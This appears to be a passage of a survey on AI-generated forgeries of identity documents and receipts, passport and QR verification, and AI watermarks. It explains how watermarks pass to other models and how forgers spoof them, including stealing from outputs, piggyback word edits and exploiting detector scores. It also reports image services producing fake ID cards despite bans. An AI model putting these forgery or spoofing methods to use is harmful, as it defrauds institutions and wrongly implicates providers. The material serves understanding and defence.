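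Indirect evidence suggests that generated handwriting can carry an individual's style. *Generating Synthetic Data with Diffusion Models for Writer Identification* (2026) reports that a program for identifying writers became more accurate when generated words were added to the real ones in its training data, which would be surprising if the generated words had lost the writers' characteristics. However, the benefit depended on the image format. Helping a program recognise a writer is also a different task from deceiving a bank's signature check, so the result does not show how often a clerk or a program would accept a generated signature.

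A signing tablet can record the speed, pressure and order of a signature's strokes, which a scan does not preserve. Ink also leaves physical traces on paper. Even a perfect match in shape would not show that the person agreed to this particular document, whereas a digital signature is tied to the exact file. A scan also loses the relief of an embossed seal, which an inspector can feel on the original, and shows only a pattern of light and shade.

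### Cases and their outcomes

Known cases probably overrepresent bad forgeries, because unnoticed fakes are rarely reported. The police notice *Potřeboval řidičský průkaz, tak si ho nechal vytvořit umělou inteligencí* (Baláková, 2026) describes a man in the Czech Republic who had never finished driving school. He emailed a town office a copy of an AI-generated driving licence to apply for a tachograph card, which he needed for a driving job. Officials recognised the fake immediately, and he confessed. He faces prosecution for forging a public document.

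In September 2026, police in Mumbai arrested a 24-year-old man who had allegedly entered a shopping mall with a bodyguard and a fake identity card from the Prime Minister's Office. The office confirmed that it had issued no such card (Dodmani, *Fake PMO ID Case*, 2026). Police told a court that he had made the card with ChatGPT and that they had found other forged documents at his home (The New Indian Express, *Mumbai man held over fake PMO ID card used ChatGPT*, 2026). The court remanded him and a second accused man in custody for 14 days (Deccan Chronicle, *Man Held For Making Fake ID To Enter Mumbai Mall Used ChatGPT*, 2026).

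Appearance played a smaller part in other arrests:

- In West Bengal, a man claiming to be a police officer demanded that traffic police find him a car home. They became suspicious and asked for his identity card, and a scan revealed that it was fake. He allegedly admitted making it with AI, according to IANS's *Man arrested in Bengal for threatening traffic cops* (2026).
- In Washington state, a woman allegedly used a stolen identity and an AI-made driving licence to seek finance for a truck worth more than $70,000. Someone alerted the victim to the application, and deputies detained the suspect when she came back to complete the purchase (Bureau of AI's *South Carolina woman arrested after allegedly using an AI-made fake driver's license*).
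- Two brothers from Gurugram, near Delhi, allegedly altered other people's identity documents with AI editing apps and obtained more than 70 online loans, worth over 10 million rupees. The lenders required no physical check. The case surfaced when a victim found loans recorded against his tax number, according to Bureau of AI's *Gurugram brothers arrested for allegedly using AI editing tools*.

The Gurugram case is the most worrying of these because the documents apparently worked dozens of times before anyone complained. If the lenders looked only at pictures, the technique didn't have to be sophisticated.

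Generated exhibits have also appeared in court. Tan and colleagues cite a California case in which the court rejected a video that purported to show a real witness and imposed a sanction for submitting it.

Reports of "AI" forgery can also exaggerate the role of AI. The website OnlyFake advertised identity documents made by "neural networks", and Cox (2026) writes in *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* that its creator, Yuriy Nazarenko, let anyone make realistic fake IDs with AI. Vinogradov thinks the site more likely filled in ready-made templates and used AI for minor parts such as portraits. If so, blocking image generators would have done little to stop the site.

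### What the image services prevent

OpenAI and Google both prohibit using their tools for fraud, but informal tests suggest that their image services have often produced official-looking documents anyway. Before Nano Banana Pro, users had shown GPT-4o generating Indian tax, identity and voter cards, according to Analytics Insight's *Google’s Nano Banana Pro Sparks Safety Concerns*. Particle.news' *Viral Demo Shows Google’s Nano Banana Pro Generates Realistic Aadhaar and PAN* reports that Times Now and other news outlets also obtained realistic cards from Google's model after Chadha's demonstration.

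These demonstrations show that the restrictions could fail, but they do not give a refusal rate. The test sets in Fu and colleagues' benchmark contain about 3,000 documents in which Nano Banana 2 had changed sensitive text such as amounts and dates, so any refusals were not enough to prevent bulk editing.

A stricter filter would also block legitimate work. Someone may want a fake receipt for a film, a training course or a fraud detector's test set, and the image alone does not show its purpose. Models that people can download and run themselves are even harder to restrict.

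Google's cards carried a visible Gemini logo and an invisible SynthID watermark. Deccan Herald noted that a determined person could remove the logo with other software. The watermark is harder to remove, but most routine identity checks do not look for it. Windows Central's *ChatGPT's new image generator is insanely good at faking receipts* said that OpenAI appeared unconcerned about fake receipts in 2025 and that bad arithmetic would likely expose them. A recipient who checks only whether a document looks right will miss both the bad arithmetic and the watermark.

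### Checking a passport's chip

A biometric passport contains a chip with the holder's details and photograph. A full electronic check works as follows:

1. A reader scans the lines of characters at the foot of the photo page. It uses the passport number, birth date and expiry date to open an encrypted connection to the chip. Some passports use a separate printed number instead.
2. The reader downloads the details, the photograph and a list of their digests. The issuing country has signed this list.
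3. The reader checks the signature on the list, and checks the signer's certificate against the issuing country's root certificate, which the inspecting authority must have obtained from a trusted source.
4. It computes the digests again from the downloaded items, which exposes any change to the name or the photograph.
5. To detect a copied chip, the reader sends a fresh challenge that the chip can answer correctly only with a secret key stored inside it. The matching public key is among the signed data. Not every passport supports this step.
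6. An officer or a camera compares the photograph from the chip with the person, and the reader compares the chip's details with the printed page.

A generated picture of a passport fails a chip check because it has no chip to connect to. Invented details on a real chip also fail, because the forger would need the issuing country's secret key to sign them. But the check cannot detect that the country issued a passport based on false papers, and someone still has to ask the issuer or search a database to learn whether the holder has reported it stolen.

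Signed QR codes apply the same principle to paper. The code on an Aadhaar card contains personal details signed by the issuing authority, and a suitable app can verify them without contacting a server. A forger can copy a genuine code onto another card, but it will show the original holder's details, so the checker has to compare them with the card and the person. A QR code that only opens a web page offers much less protection, because a forger can build the page too.

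A digital driving licence adds a key stored in the holder's phone. The issuer signs the licence data, and the phone uses its own key to answer a fresh challenge from the reader. A screenshot cannot answer the challenge, so an inspector should not accept one.

Many kinds of document can be checked with the issuer, without any cryptography. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) recommends comparing a screenshot of a bank transfer with the ledger, a picture of a contract with the signed original, and an official notice with the records of the institution named on it. The person checking should find the issuer's contact details independently, since a forged letter can include a forged telephone number.

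### When only a scan is available

An emailed photograph of a passport has none of the chip's protection. Landlords, small employers and online lenders often receive only a photograph, and many have no access to official registers. Vinogradov reports that Singapore's financial regulator has advised institutions to check holograms and microprinting. One way to do this is to ask the applicant for a short video of the card being tilted. A video tests more than a still picture, but video generators are improving too, so it is a weaker check than a digital signature from the issuer.

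Stricter checks can exclude honest people. Some have no passport, or an identity card without a chip, or a phone that cannot read one. Others have documents from an authority that does not answer enquiries from abroad. A lender that requires a chip will turn these applicants away, while one that judges scans by eye will wrongly reject some of them and still accept forgeries. Offering an in-person appointment, or contacting the issuer directly with the applicant's permission, costs more but gives them a way to prove who they are.

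Receipts are harder to confirm, because most shops have no public service for checking them. An employer can match the amount and date to a company card's transactions, but not if the employee paid in cash. One practitioner quoted by ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, had "yet to see an AI‑generated receipt that would genuinely fool me", but someone who had been fooled would not know it. ICAEW also gives sounder advice, which is to allow the people who approve claims enough time to ask whether the purchase makes sense.

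## Invisible watermarks and how models inherit them through training

The identity cards that Google's model generated carried an invisible SynthID watermark as well as a visible logo. If a model inherits a watermark like this from another company's output in its training data, a detector may attribute the model's own output to that company. How easily this happens depends on how the watermark works.

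### Marking text with a secret key

When a language model picks its next token at random from the probable ones, the choice often hardly matters. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "The weather today was cold and", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". A text watermark uses such choices to leave a pattern.

In a well-known watermarking design that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a program splits the vocabulary into two lists before each new token, using a secret key and the last few tokens. One list, which holds a share γ of the vocabulary, is favoured. The program adds a constant, δ, to the model's score for each token on that list, which multiplies the token's weight by e^δ before the weights are rescaled into probabilities.

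Suppose γ is 0.25, all tokens are equally likely and δ is 1.1, which triples the weight of each favoured token. The favoured quarter then has a total weight of 0.75, the same as the other three quarters combined, so half of the chosen tokens are favoured. Words that have to be right rarely change, because if one unfavoured token already has a probability of 99%, tripling the weight of every alternative lowers it only to 97%.

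The detector needs the key but not the model. It reconstructs the lists, counts the favoured tokens, G, among all T tokens, and computes

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

Here γT is the number of favoured tokens expected in unmarked text, and the square root is the standard deviation of that number. With T = 200 and γ = 0.25, the expected number is 50 and the standard deviation is about 6.1. If the detector finds 100 favoured tokens, z is 50/6.1, or 8.2. Unmarked text would contain at least that many about 3 times in 100 trillion. *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models* (Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold at z = 4, which unmarked material exceeds by chance about 3 times in 100,000.

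The z-score depends heavily on the length of the text tested. If half the tokens in a 20-token sentence are favoured, z is only 2.6. Inserting the marked 200-token passage into 1,800 tokens of unmarked text and testing the whole document also gives a z of 2.6.

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, chooses words through a knockout tournament instead of using a favoured list. The program draws several candidates using the model's usual probabilities. In each round, the key and the preceding words determine the candidates' scores, and the candidate with the higher score wins. In a single round with two draws, for example, "overcast" and "grey" might be equally likely, with each scoring 0 or 1. If "overcast" scores 1 and "grey" scores 0, "overcast" wins unless both draws are "grey", so its probability rises from 50% to 75%. The scores may be reversed after different words, so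 each word still appears about half the time over many sentences. But a detector with the key can measure that 62.5% of the chosen words score 1, compared with an expected 50% in unmarked text.

Claude's watermark is a version of this method. Anthropic reports that it works poorly on short passages and is sparser in factual text and code, where fewer words can vary. When Claude only proofreads a text, it may change too few words for the watermark to be detected. A positive result does not show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. Nor does a negative result show that a person wrote the text, since another company's model would use a different key or method.

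### Marking pictures before or after generation

The most flexible way to mark a picture is to alter its finished pixels, because this works with any generator. One neural network makes a faint change and another learns to read it. The method also works on photographs, which makes it useful to a forger who gets hold of the first network. SynthID also hides its signal in the picture, video or sound recording itself, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026).

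A diffusion model starts from random noise, so its operator can put the watermark there instead. Kociszewski, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2026), in *SERUM*, replace the usual noise η with

η′ = √(1−α) · η + √α · A

where A is a fixed noise pattern that serves as the watermark and α sets its strength. The squares of the two weights add up to 1, which keeps the mixture about as strong as ordinary noise. The team chose α = 0.5, so the fixed pattern and the fresh noise have equal weight. The resulting pictures look normal, although shapes and perspective may differ slightly from those the unmarked noise would have produced.

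Several earlier methods detect a watermark in a picture's starting noise by running the generation process backwards to recover that noise. SERUM instead trains a small network to recognise the watermark's effects on the finished picture. This cut the time to check 5,000 pictures from about two hours to two and a half minutes.

A watermark in the noise from which a picture is generated can survive edits that destroy one in the pixels. After random rotations of up to 90 degrees, Kociszewski and colleagues detected 99.3% of Stable Diffusion 2.1 pictures marked by SERUM, a noise-based method, compared with 4.3% for TrustMark, a pixel-based one. Both detectors were set to a 1% false positive rate. Some of the difference comes from training, since SERUM's detector caught only 18% of rotated pictures when its training included no rotations. TrustMark affected image quality less, and a noise-based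 mark cannot be added to an existing picture.

### Where companies use them

Google first used SynthID on its own output. Google DeepMind (2024) said it would open-source its text method so that other developers could build it into their models. According to the EBU, journalists and early testers got access to a detector in 2025, and Google then added detection to Gemini, Chrome and Search in late 2025 and 2026.

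In May 2026, OpenAI adopted SynthID for its images and joined the C2PA standard, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID*. OpenAI says the two complement each other because C2PA metadata can hold more information, while a SynthID watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. OpenAI also says it extended SynthID to audio on 31 July and began marking text in the EU on 5 October. Its text method is apparently called textGrain, a name that appears in OpenAI's help pages.

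Apple followed with iOS 27.2, which adds SynthID watermarks to pictures from its Image Playground app and to some photos edited with AI (Chawake, 2026, *iOS 27.2 adds hidden SynthID watermark to AI images on iPhone*).

On 7 October 2026, Google opened its standalone detector to everyone. Simons (2026) reports in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that the detector checks pictures, video and audio for SynthID marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow. Google does not allow bulk queries. Rijo (2026) points out in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that a negative result does not prove a person made the file. gen-ai.news reports that, by Google's count, more than 180 billion items carry the watermark.

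Detection of Claude's text watermark is more restricted. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations among those eligible for a private preview. Anthropic has added the watermark to many older models, but it may be unreliable on some of them if a developer changes the settings that control randomness.

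### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable and detectable form, with a transition period for models launched earlier. According to Anthropic, around 190 organisations signed a code of practice on how to comply. Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit marking to one region. The duty depends on what a system produces. According to UNU, Google has to mark text, images, audio and video, while Anthropic's duty is narrower because Claude does not natively generate audio or video.

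China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. They require visible or audible labels on content that could mislead the public, and hidden labels in a file's metadata that identify the service provider. They encourage invisible watermarks but do not require them. The rules also forbid anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding the labels, or from supplying tools to do so. A developer whose model picked up a watermark by accident would probably not break this ban, because it applies to malicious acts.

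California's AI Transparency Act covers generative systems with more than a million monthly users. An amendment in October 2025 moved its start date to 2 August 2026. The act requires providers to offer a free detection tool and to include hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, but not in text. Each disclosure must identify the provider, the system and the time of creation, as far as is technically feasible. A watermark that only indicates "marked" or "unmarked" cannot hold these details, so a provider would need a watermark that carries more data, or a metadata record as well.

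### How a language model inherits a watermark

A text watermark is hard for readers to notice because the words it favours depend on the words before them. With a fixed key, however, it always favours the same continuations after the same few words. A model trained on enough marked text can therefore learn, for example, that "overcast" follows "was cold and" unusually often. It learns this without the key, as it learns any other pattern in the text.

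Gu and colleagues showed in 2023 that a language model could learn to produce watermarked text by training on another model's watermarked output. This makes it possible to build a watermark into a model's weights, and *OpenMarkX* (2025) compares its own method of doing this with Gu's. Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that inherited watermarks can also reveal what a model was trained on. According to a summary by Meintz and colleagues, when Sander's team fine-tuned a model on watermarked text, traces of the watermark remained in its output.

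The 2024 test for an inherited mark uses the same arithmetic as an ordinary detector. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes how the tester feeds watermarked text to the suspect model, records the model's most probable next token at each position, and counts how many are on the favoured list. A model that has never encountered the watermark should score close to γ. The tester also has to allow for copying, because a model may repeat a favoured phrase from the input text.

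Combining many predictions makes a faint trace detectable. Suppose that training raises the share of favoured tokens from 25% to 26%. Over 100,000 independent predictions, that is 1,000 more favoured tokens than expected, which gives a z-score of 7.3. In a single 200-token answer, it is only two more than expected, which gives a z-score of 0.3. The owner of the training data may therefore be able to prove statistically that a model inherited the watermark, even though no ordinary answer from the model would test as marked.

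The test also assumes that the watermark influences each token separately. WaterMax breaks this assumption, and the same 2025 study obtained a p-value of one in a million using WaterMax when chance alone should have produced an unremarkable result. A careless accuser could mistake that for proof against an innocent developer.

Later studies extend the result to the ways developers copy each other's models. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the output of a "teacher". *TextSeal* (2026) tested three watermarks, including SynthID, on a teacher's written reasoning, and all three passed to the students. The students improved by 10–15% on a test of school mathematics, and the watermarks did not significantly change that gain. A developer would therefore see no drop in performance that might reveal the data were marked.

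TextSeal's test requires access to the student's predictions, which a competitor is unlikely to provide. *Watermark Basins* (2026) describes a method that needs only the suspect model's answers. It calculates how training on those answers would change a separate, unmarked model, and removes the changes that the task would cause. It then checks whether the remainder matches the real key more closely than it matches decoy keys that the teacher never used. The decoys help distinguish an inherited mark from a general resemblance between two models.

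A student model may be able to inherit a watermark without seeing the teacher's text. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), students received only numerical scores from another model but still acquired a watermark, which appeared in the form of their answers and their choice of solution. The watermark remained detectable after further training, although deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it.

Rewording is a serious weakness in all watermarking methods that rely on word choice. *Asking Back* (2026) notes that paraphrasing a teacher's answers before training on them can remove the watermark and keep the knowledge. The paper proposes marking the teacher's behaviour instead, for example by having it occasionally ask a follow-up question, a habit that a student may copy. Inherited watermarks are therefore most likely to expose developers who copy carelessly or don't know that their data contain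 a watermark.

### Why images gave conflicting results

Meintz and colleagues tested whether four existing watermarks for diffusion models survive training. They generated marked pictures with one model, trained a second model on them, and checked the second model's pictures for the watermarks. With latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, which work on a compressed version of each picture, detection fell to 1%. This was no better than chance, since the false positive rate was also 1%. Even 800 rounds of training on a single marked picture did not transfer a watermark.

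Stable Diffusion failed to inherit the four tested watermarks for two reasons. One watermark disappeared when the model's encoder compressed and restored the picture, because compression filters out fine detail. The other three survived this step but disappeared during training, when the model learned to remove noise from the compressed pictures. Models that work directly on pixels did inherit some marks, but they produced pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels.

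Some image generators resemble language models more closely, because they build a picture from a sequence of tokens. A favoured list works here too, but encoding the finished picture again does not recover exactly the same tokens. *BitMark for Infinity* (Kerner, Meintz and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the generator Infinity, only 2.4% of tokens matched, compared with 77% of the bits that made them up. The paper's watermark, BitMark, therefore favours certain short sequences of bits. About 50% of the sequences in an unmarked picture are on the favoured list, compared with 57.6% in a marked one. The difference is small, but a picture contains so many bits that the average z was 88.

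BitMark survived training almost completely. Kerner and colleagues fine-tuned a second copy of Infinity on 1,000 marked pictures, and 99.7% of its output then tested as marked at a 1% false positive rate. The figure was 98.9% when the second model was Stable Diffusion 2.1, the version in which the earlier watermarks had vanished. The researchers attribute this to BitMark's small changes to both the broad features and the fine detail of a picture.

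SERUM's results are more mixed. Kociszewski and colleagues trained other diffusion models on 5,000 watermarked pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1. The watermark's detection rate in those models' output ranged from 52% to 97%, depending on the model and on whether training adjusted all of its weights or only a small add-on.

| Watermark | Model that made the training pictures | Model trained on them | Its pictures that tested as marked |
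|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Signature, PRC and Tree-Ring | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 1% (chance) |
| Tree-Ring | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | A small pixel-based diffusion model | 80.4% |
| WIAR, a favoured-token method | VAR or RAR, which build pictures from tokens | The same model | 29–38% |
| BitMark | Infinity | Infinity | 99.7% |
| BitMark | Infinity | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 98.9% |
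| SERUM | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion 1.4, add-on only | 52.3% |
| SERUM | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion 1.4, all weights | 77.1% |
| SERUM | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SANA | 96.8% |

SERUM describes itself as the first known demonstration of a watermark passing from a diffusion model's output to another model. The Tree-Ring result is an earlier example, though the second model's pictures were tiny. Inheritance depends on the particular combination of watermark and models. WIAR, for instance, passed between copies of the same model but not between VAR and RAR in either direction.

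All these image results come from overlapping teams at one German institute, CISPA, and the researchers designed BitMark, SERUM and WIAR themselves, so independent replication would be valuable. Another design, *HMARK* (2025), also tries to make watermarks inheritable by altering the features that represent a picture's content, on the reasoning that diffusion models must learn them. In audio, *LambdaMark* (2026) reports consistently high detection in three generators fine-tuned on marked speech. Only one of the three inherited an earlier audio watermark, and only from one of the two speech collections tested.

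### Catching a copier or naming the wrong company

The studies tested inheritance mainly as a way for an owner to discover that someone has trained on its output. There is good evidence that this works, at least when the training set is mostly marked material. Even WIAR's modest rates are enough, because if 30 of 100 pictures from a suspect model test as marked when chance would produce one, coincidence is not a plausible explanation.

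Such a result shows that a model was exposed to marked content, but not how the developer got that content. The developer may have collected pictures that users had posted publicly, without querying the owner's model. As marked items spread, this innocent explanation becomes more plausible. The tests also do not show how much marked content a large, mixed training set would need to produce such a result. In the image experiments, every picture used for fine-tuning was marked, whereas a large training set might contain only a few marked pictures among millions.

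The risk of false attribution is an inference from the same measurements. The image studies showed that a second model's pictures can trigger the first model's detector, but they did not test whether a journalist or a court would then name the first company as the source. The detector would give them little reason to doubt that attribution. If it flags every picture from the original Infinity and 99.7% of those from the fine-tuned copy, a positive result is only 1.003 times as likely for the original, so it barely helps distinguish which of the two models made a picture.

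The inherited pattern really is in the picture, so a lower false positive rate would not help, just as it would not help against forgery. The mistake is to conclude that only the watermark's owner could have put the pattern there. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one unmarked item in a million, but a tenth of all items from sources other than the owner come from models that reproduce the watermark 1% of the time. The detector then flags about one in 1,000 items from those other sources, although nobody has forged anything.

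Simons writes that a SynthID watermark "almost guarantees" that AI generated a file. If another model learned to reproduce the watermark through training, that conclusion would still mostly hold, because that model is an AI too. But the watermark would be weaker evidence that Google or OpenAI made the file, which matters if the picture is defamatory or illegal. None of these experiments included SynthID's image watermark, so it is unknown whether it survives training in this way.

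For text, false attribution looks less likely at present. TextSeal found that SynthID's text watermark passes to student models, but its test combined many predictions and did not measure whether a single answer would be flagged. A student trained almost entirely on one teacher's output might inherit a mark strong enough to flag a single answer. Anthropic warns that detecting its watermark is "not fully conclusive", because Claude may only have edited the text or someone may have changed it later. Neither example covers text written by another company's model trained on Claude's answers.

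Companies can reduce the risk by reporting only that a file contains their watermark, not that their model made it. They could also change keys with each new model, so that a retired key in a supposedly new file would be a reason to investigate. If a file has valid Content Credentials, they are better evidence of which company signed it. The absence of credentials is not conclusive, because a screenshot removes them and may leave the watermark in place.

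## Forging watermarks in text

A forger tries to cause false attribution, either by learning to imitate a watermark or by altering text that already has one. An inherited watermark can also cause false attribution by accident.

### What a forger wants and what a forger can see

A forger wants people to blame a provider for text that its model did not write. Hateful text with a forged watermark could damage the provider's reputation. Some watermarks also encode a customer's identity, so a forgery could incriminate an individual, as Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) warn in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*. Claude's watermark does not identify users, according to Anthropic, so forging it could implicate only the company. Forgery can also help people evade accountability, as Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) point out in *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model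 Watermarks*. For example, a provider could blame a forger for harmful text that its own model wrote.

How hard a watermark is to forge depends on what the forger has access to. Someone with the secret key can mark any text they generate, and the result is practically impossible to tell from genuine watermarked text. Most forgers have only the chatbot's output and perhaps a detector's answers.

*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) measured how much access to a detector helps forgers. The researchers tried to add four watermarks to 1,000 human-written answers, with the detector set to a 0.1% false positive rate. Without access to the detector, at most 0.4% of the forgeries passed. At most 1.1% passed when the detector returned only "marked" or "not marked", but as many as 79% passed when it returned a score for every token. Publishing a single score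 for the whole text is almost as risky, because a forger can change one word and see how the score changes.

### Learning which words the key favours

A forger can estimate which words the key boosts by comparing marked text with ordinary text. If "overcast" follows "was cold and" 30% of the time in a chatbot's answers but 15% of the time in ordinary text, the key probably boosts "overcast" after that phrase. With many such estimates, the forger can have another model write new text that uses the boosted words more often.

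Jovanović and colleagues showed in 2024 that forging a text watermark was cheap. They collected 30,000 answers from a watermarked model, which would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's prices at the time. More than 80% of the texts they then generated both passed a detector with a 0.1% false positive rate and met a minimum quality score from GPT-4. Forgery worked about as well for harmful requests as for harmless ones, even when the watermarked model refused all the harmful ones. The forgers had learned the watermark from its harmless answers and used another model, less likely to refuse, to write the harmful text.

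A yes-or-no detector is more useful to a forger who has already made such estimates. Jovanović and colleagues found that the success rate approached 100% when they counted only the best of five attempts, which a forger could pick out with a detector.

Watermarks are harder to learn when the favoured list depends on more of the preceding words. A vocabulary of 10,000 tokens gives 10,000 possible one-token contexts but a trillion three-token contexts, and 30,000 answers cover very few of the trillion. The main watermark in the 2024 study looked at three preceding tokens, but whether it favoured a given word depended on at most one of them. Against a version that used all three, success fell to between 54% and 77%. However, each edit disturbs more of the watermark when the context is longer, so an honest user's changes are more likely to erase it.

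Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkSec*, later got very different results when they tested two forgery methods against four versions of the favoured-list watermark, with 100 texts for each combination. The detector accepted only 0–1% of the texts forged with the 2024 method. It accepted 98–100% of those forged with the other method, and 47–64% were both accepted and of acceptable quality. The same detector accepted only 56–80% of genuine marked texts, so a very strong watermark signal does not prove that a text is genuine.

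The comparison does not show that the 2024 method never worked, because the successful method had much better access. The successful method used about 20,000 queries about individual tokens and the model's scores for them, while the 2024 method had only a collection of finished texts. The strength of the watermark may also matter. Gloaguen and colleagues got high success rates from the 2024 method with a three-token context, but they used a stronger watermark than Li and colleagues, who used a weaker one throughout. A stronger watermark is easier to detect but also gives a forger a clearer pattern to learn.

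Forgers can also train a model on marked text, deliberately producing the inheritance described earlier. Earlier methods trained on up to 10,000 examples, but *RLSpoofer* (Huang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) needed only 100 pairs, each containing an unmarked passage and a watermarked model's rewording of it. It rewarded a small model for preserving the meaning while choosing words typical of the marked versions. Against a watermark called PF, 62% of its texts passed as watermarked with their meaning largely intact, compared with 6% for the earlier methods. That gap is unusually large. Against the favoured-list watermark, one of the earlier methods reached 36% even with a much smaller model.

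These researchers all attacked watermarks they had installed on openly available models. Their results show that the designs are vulnerable, but not how often attacks would succeed against the watermark in Claude or Gemini today.

### Changing a few words of genuine text

A forger can start with text that already has the watermark, without learning anything about the key. The forger asks the chatbot for a harmless passage, then changes the words that matter most. Researchers call this piggyback spoofing. According to *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (2024), it takes a single query, whereas earlier forgery methods usually needed millions of watermarked tokens.

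Suppose a 200-token answer says that a medicine is safe in pregnancy and that doctors recommend it. Changing "safe" to "dangerous" and "recommend" to "forbid" reverses the advice. If 100 of the tokens were favoured, as in the earlier example, z was 8.2 before the edit. If both original words were favoured and neither replacement is, the count falls to 98 and z only to 48/6.12, or 7.8. The count in genuine passages of this length typically varies by about 7 either way, so nobody could notice a drop of 2.

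Each change also affects the tokens after it, because their favoured lists depend on the changed word. With a three-token context, one change affects four tokens. On average two of the four were favoured before, and one will be afterwards by chance, so each change costs about one favoured token:

| Scattered changes in 200 tokens | Favoured tokens expected | z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 8.2 |
| 2 | 98 | 7.8 |
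| 10 | 90 | 6.5 |
| 25 | 75 | 4.1 |
| 30 | 70 | 3.3 |

With a detection threshold of 4, a forger could change about one word in eight before the detector stopped flagging the passage as watermarked. In an example from *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025), a forger turned praise into harsh criticism, and the share of favoured words fell only from 95% to 85%.

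This weakness exists because providers want watermarks to survive editing. A watermark that disappeared after a few edits would not help catch a student who reworded a sentence or two of a chatbot's essay. Anthropic says light editing probably won't remove Claude's watermark completely. But a detector that counts favoured words cannot distinguish a corrected comma from a reversed medical recommendation, so a watermark that survives more editing also lets a forger insert more false or hateful material.

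One response is to make the watermark depend on meaning. The program converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and uses this to choose the favoured words. A change in meaning should then change which words are favoured and break the watermark. However, *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) reports that standard embeddings often fail to register a small edit that reverses the sense. The study that gave the praise example therefore trained an embedding to react to distortions of meaning and ignore harmless rewording. This improves the compromise, but the protection still depends on how well the embedding distinguishes the two.

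*Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) instead combines a robust watermark with a fragile one. If only the robust one survives, the model probably wrote the original and somebody changed it later. That would protect the provider from blame for the altered medical advice. The watermarks would not show whether the change was a forgery or a correction, so someone would still have to read the text.

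### Finding traces of incomplete knowledge

Forgers who learn from examples know best which tokens the key favours after phrases they have seen often. Gloaguen and colleagues built a test for this unevenness. In a genuine passage, half of the tokens might be favoured after common and rare phrases alike. In a forged one, 75% might be favoured after common phrases but only 25%, the chance rate, after rare ones. If a 200-token passage has 100 tokens after each kind of phrase, both versions contain 100 favoured tokens and have a z-score of 8.2. Only the forged version shows a link between how common a phrase is and whether a favoured token follows it.

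Genuine text can also show such a link, because many common phrases, such as "the United States of America", are fixed and leave the watermark little room to affect the wording. To allow for this, the provider can have its own model continue from the first few words of the suspect text. If the link differs too much between the two texts, the suspect text is probably forged.

The test works well on long texts. With the false alarm rate set to 1%, it caught 16–62% of forgeries at 500 tokens, depending on the watermark and the forgery method, and 91–100% at 3,000 tokens. Most of the forged texts in the study had fewer than 400 tokens, so the researchers joined several together to reach these lengths. A provider could do the same with a series of posts from one account, but the test would often miss a single defamatory paragraph.

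The test does not flag genuine text as forged just because people have edited it. This protects honest editors, but it also makes the test unlikely to catch the altered medical advice, where almost all the words came from the model. The test also offers little protection if the key leaks, because a forger with the key has no gaps in their knowledge. Gloaguen and colleagues acknowledge that future forgers may learn the favoured lists without leaving these traces.

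### Publishing half of the watermark

Providers could also design the watermark so that forgeries can be detected. Milis and colleagues use two keys and pick one at random for each token. The provider publishes a detector for one key and keeps the other secret. In genuine text, both keys give similar scores. A forger who relies on the public detector can raise only the public score, and the provider can test whether the gap between the scores is too large to be due to chance.

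In the experiments, a forger who could see the public score of every token fooled the public detector with almost every text, but the provider's private tests caught most of them. A more careful forger stopped before the gap between the public and private results became obvious, and about 45% of those texts passed the private tests too. Limiting the public detector to yes-or-no answers would prevent most of these forgeries. But other companies could not then build the detector into their own products, because anyone who runs it themselves can read the token scores.

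The second key does not help when someone changes only a few words, because such edits weaken both halves about equally. Forged text also still passes the public detector. Someone who relies on that result alone would still blame the provider, and would have to take the provider's word that its private test had found a forgery.

### Signatures hidden in the wording

With a favoured-list watermark, the key that detects the mark can also create it. A provider that published its full key would let anyone forge the watermark. If the provider keeps the key secret and is later accused of wrongdoing, a court may have to ask it to test the evidence against itself. A digital signature avoids both problems, because the public key can check a signature but cannot make one.

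Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, hide such a signature in the text itself:

1. The model writes an opening block of text as usual.
2. A program computes a digest of the block and signs it with the secret key, which produces a string of bits.
3. The model writes another short block, and the program computes a single bit from it with a hash function. If that bit does not match the next bit of the signature, the model tries different wording until it does.
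4. The model repeats this for every bit. A reader's software can then recover the signature from the wording and check it with the public key.

Most watermarks guarantee only what cryptographers call soundness, which means that text written without any knowledge of the key will almost never test as marked. This protects ordinary writers, but it says nothing about a forger who has studied marked text. Unforgeability covers that case. Let pk be the public key, t₁, t₂, … the genuine marked texts that a forger has obtained, and f the text that the forger produces. A watermark is unforgeable if, for every forger with realistic computing power,

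Pr[Detect(pk, f) = true and f shares no run of k tokens with t₁, t₂, …] ≤ negl(λ)

A forger has almost no chance of producing text that passes as watermarked without copying at least k consecutive tokens from a genuine watermarked text. The number λ sets the strength of the keys, and negl(λ) is a probability that shrinks extremely fast as λ grows.

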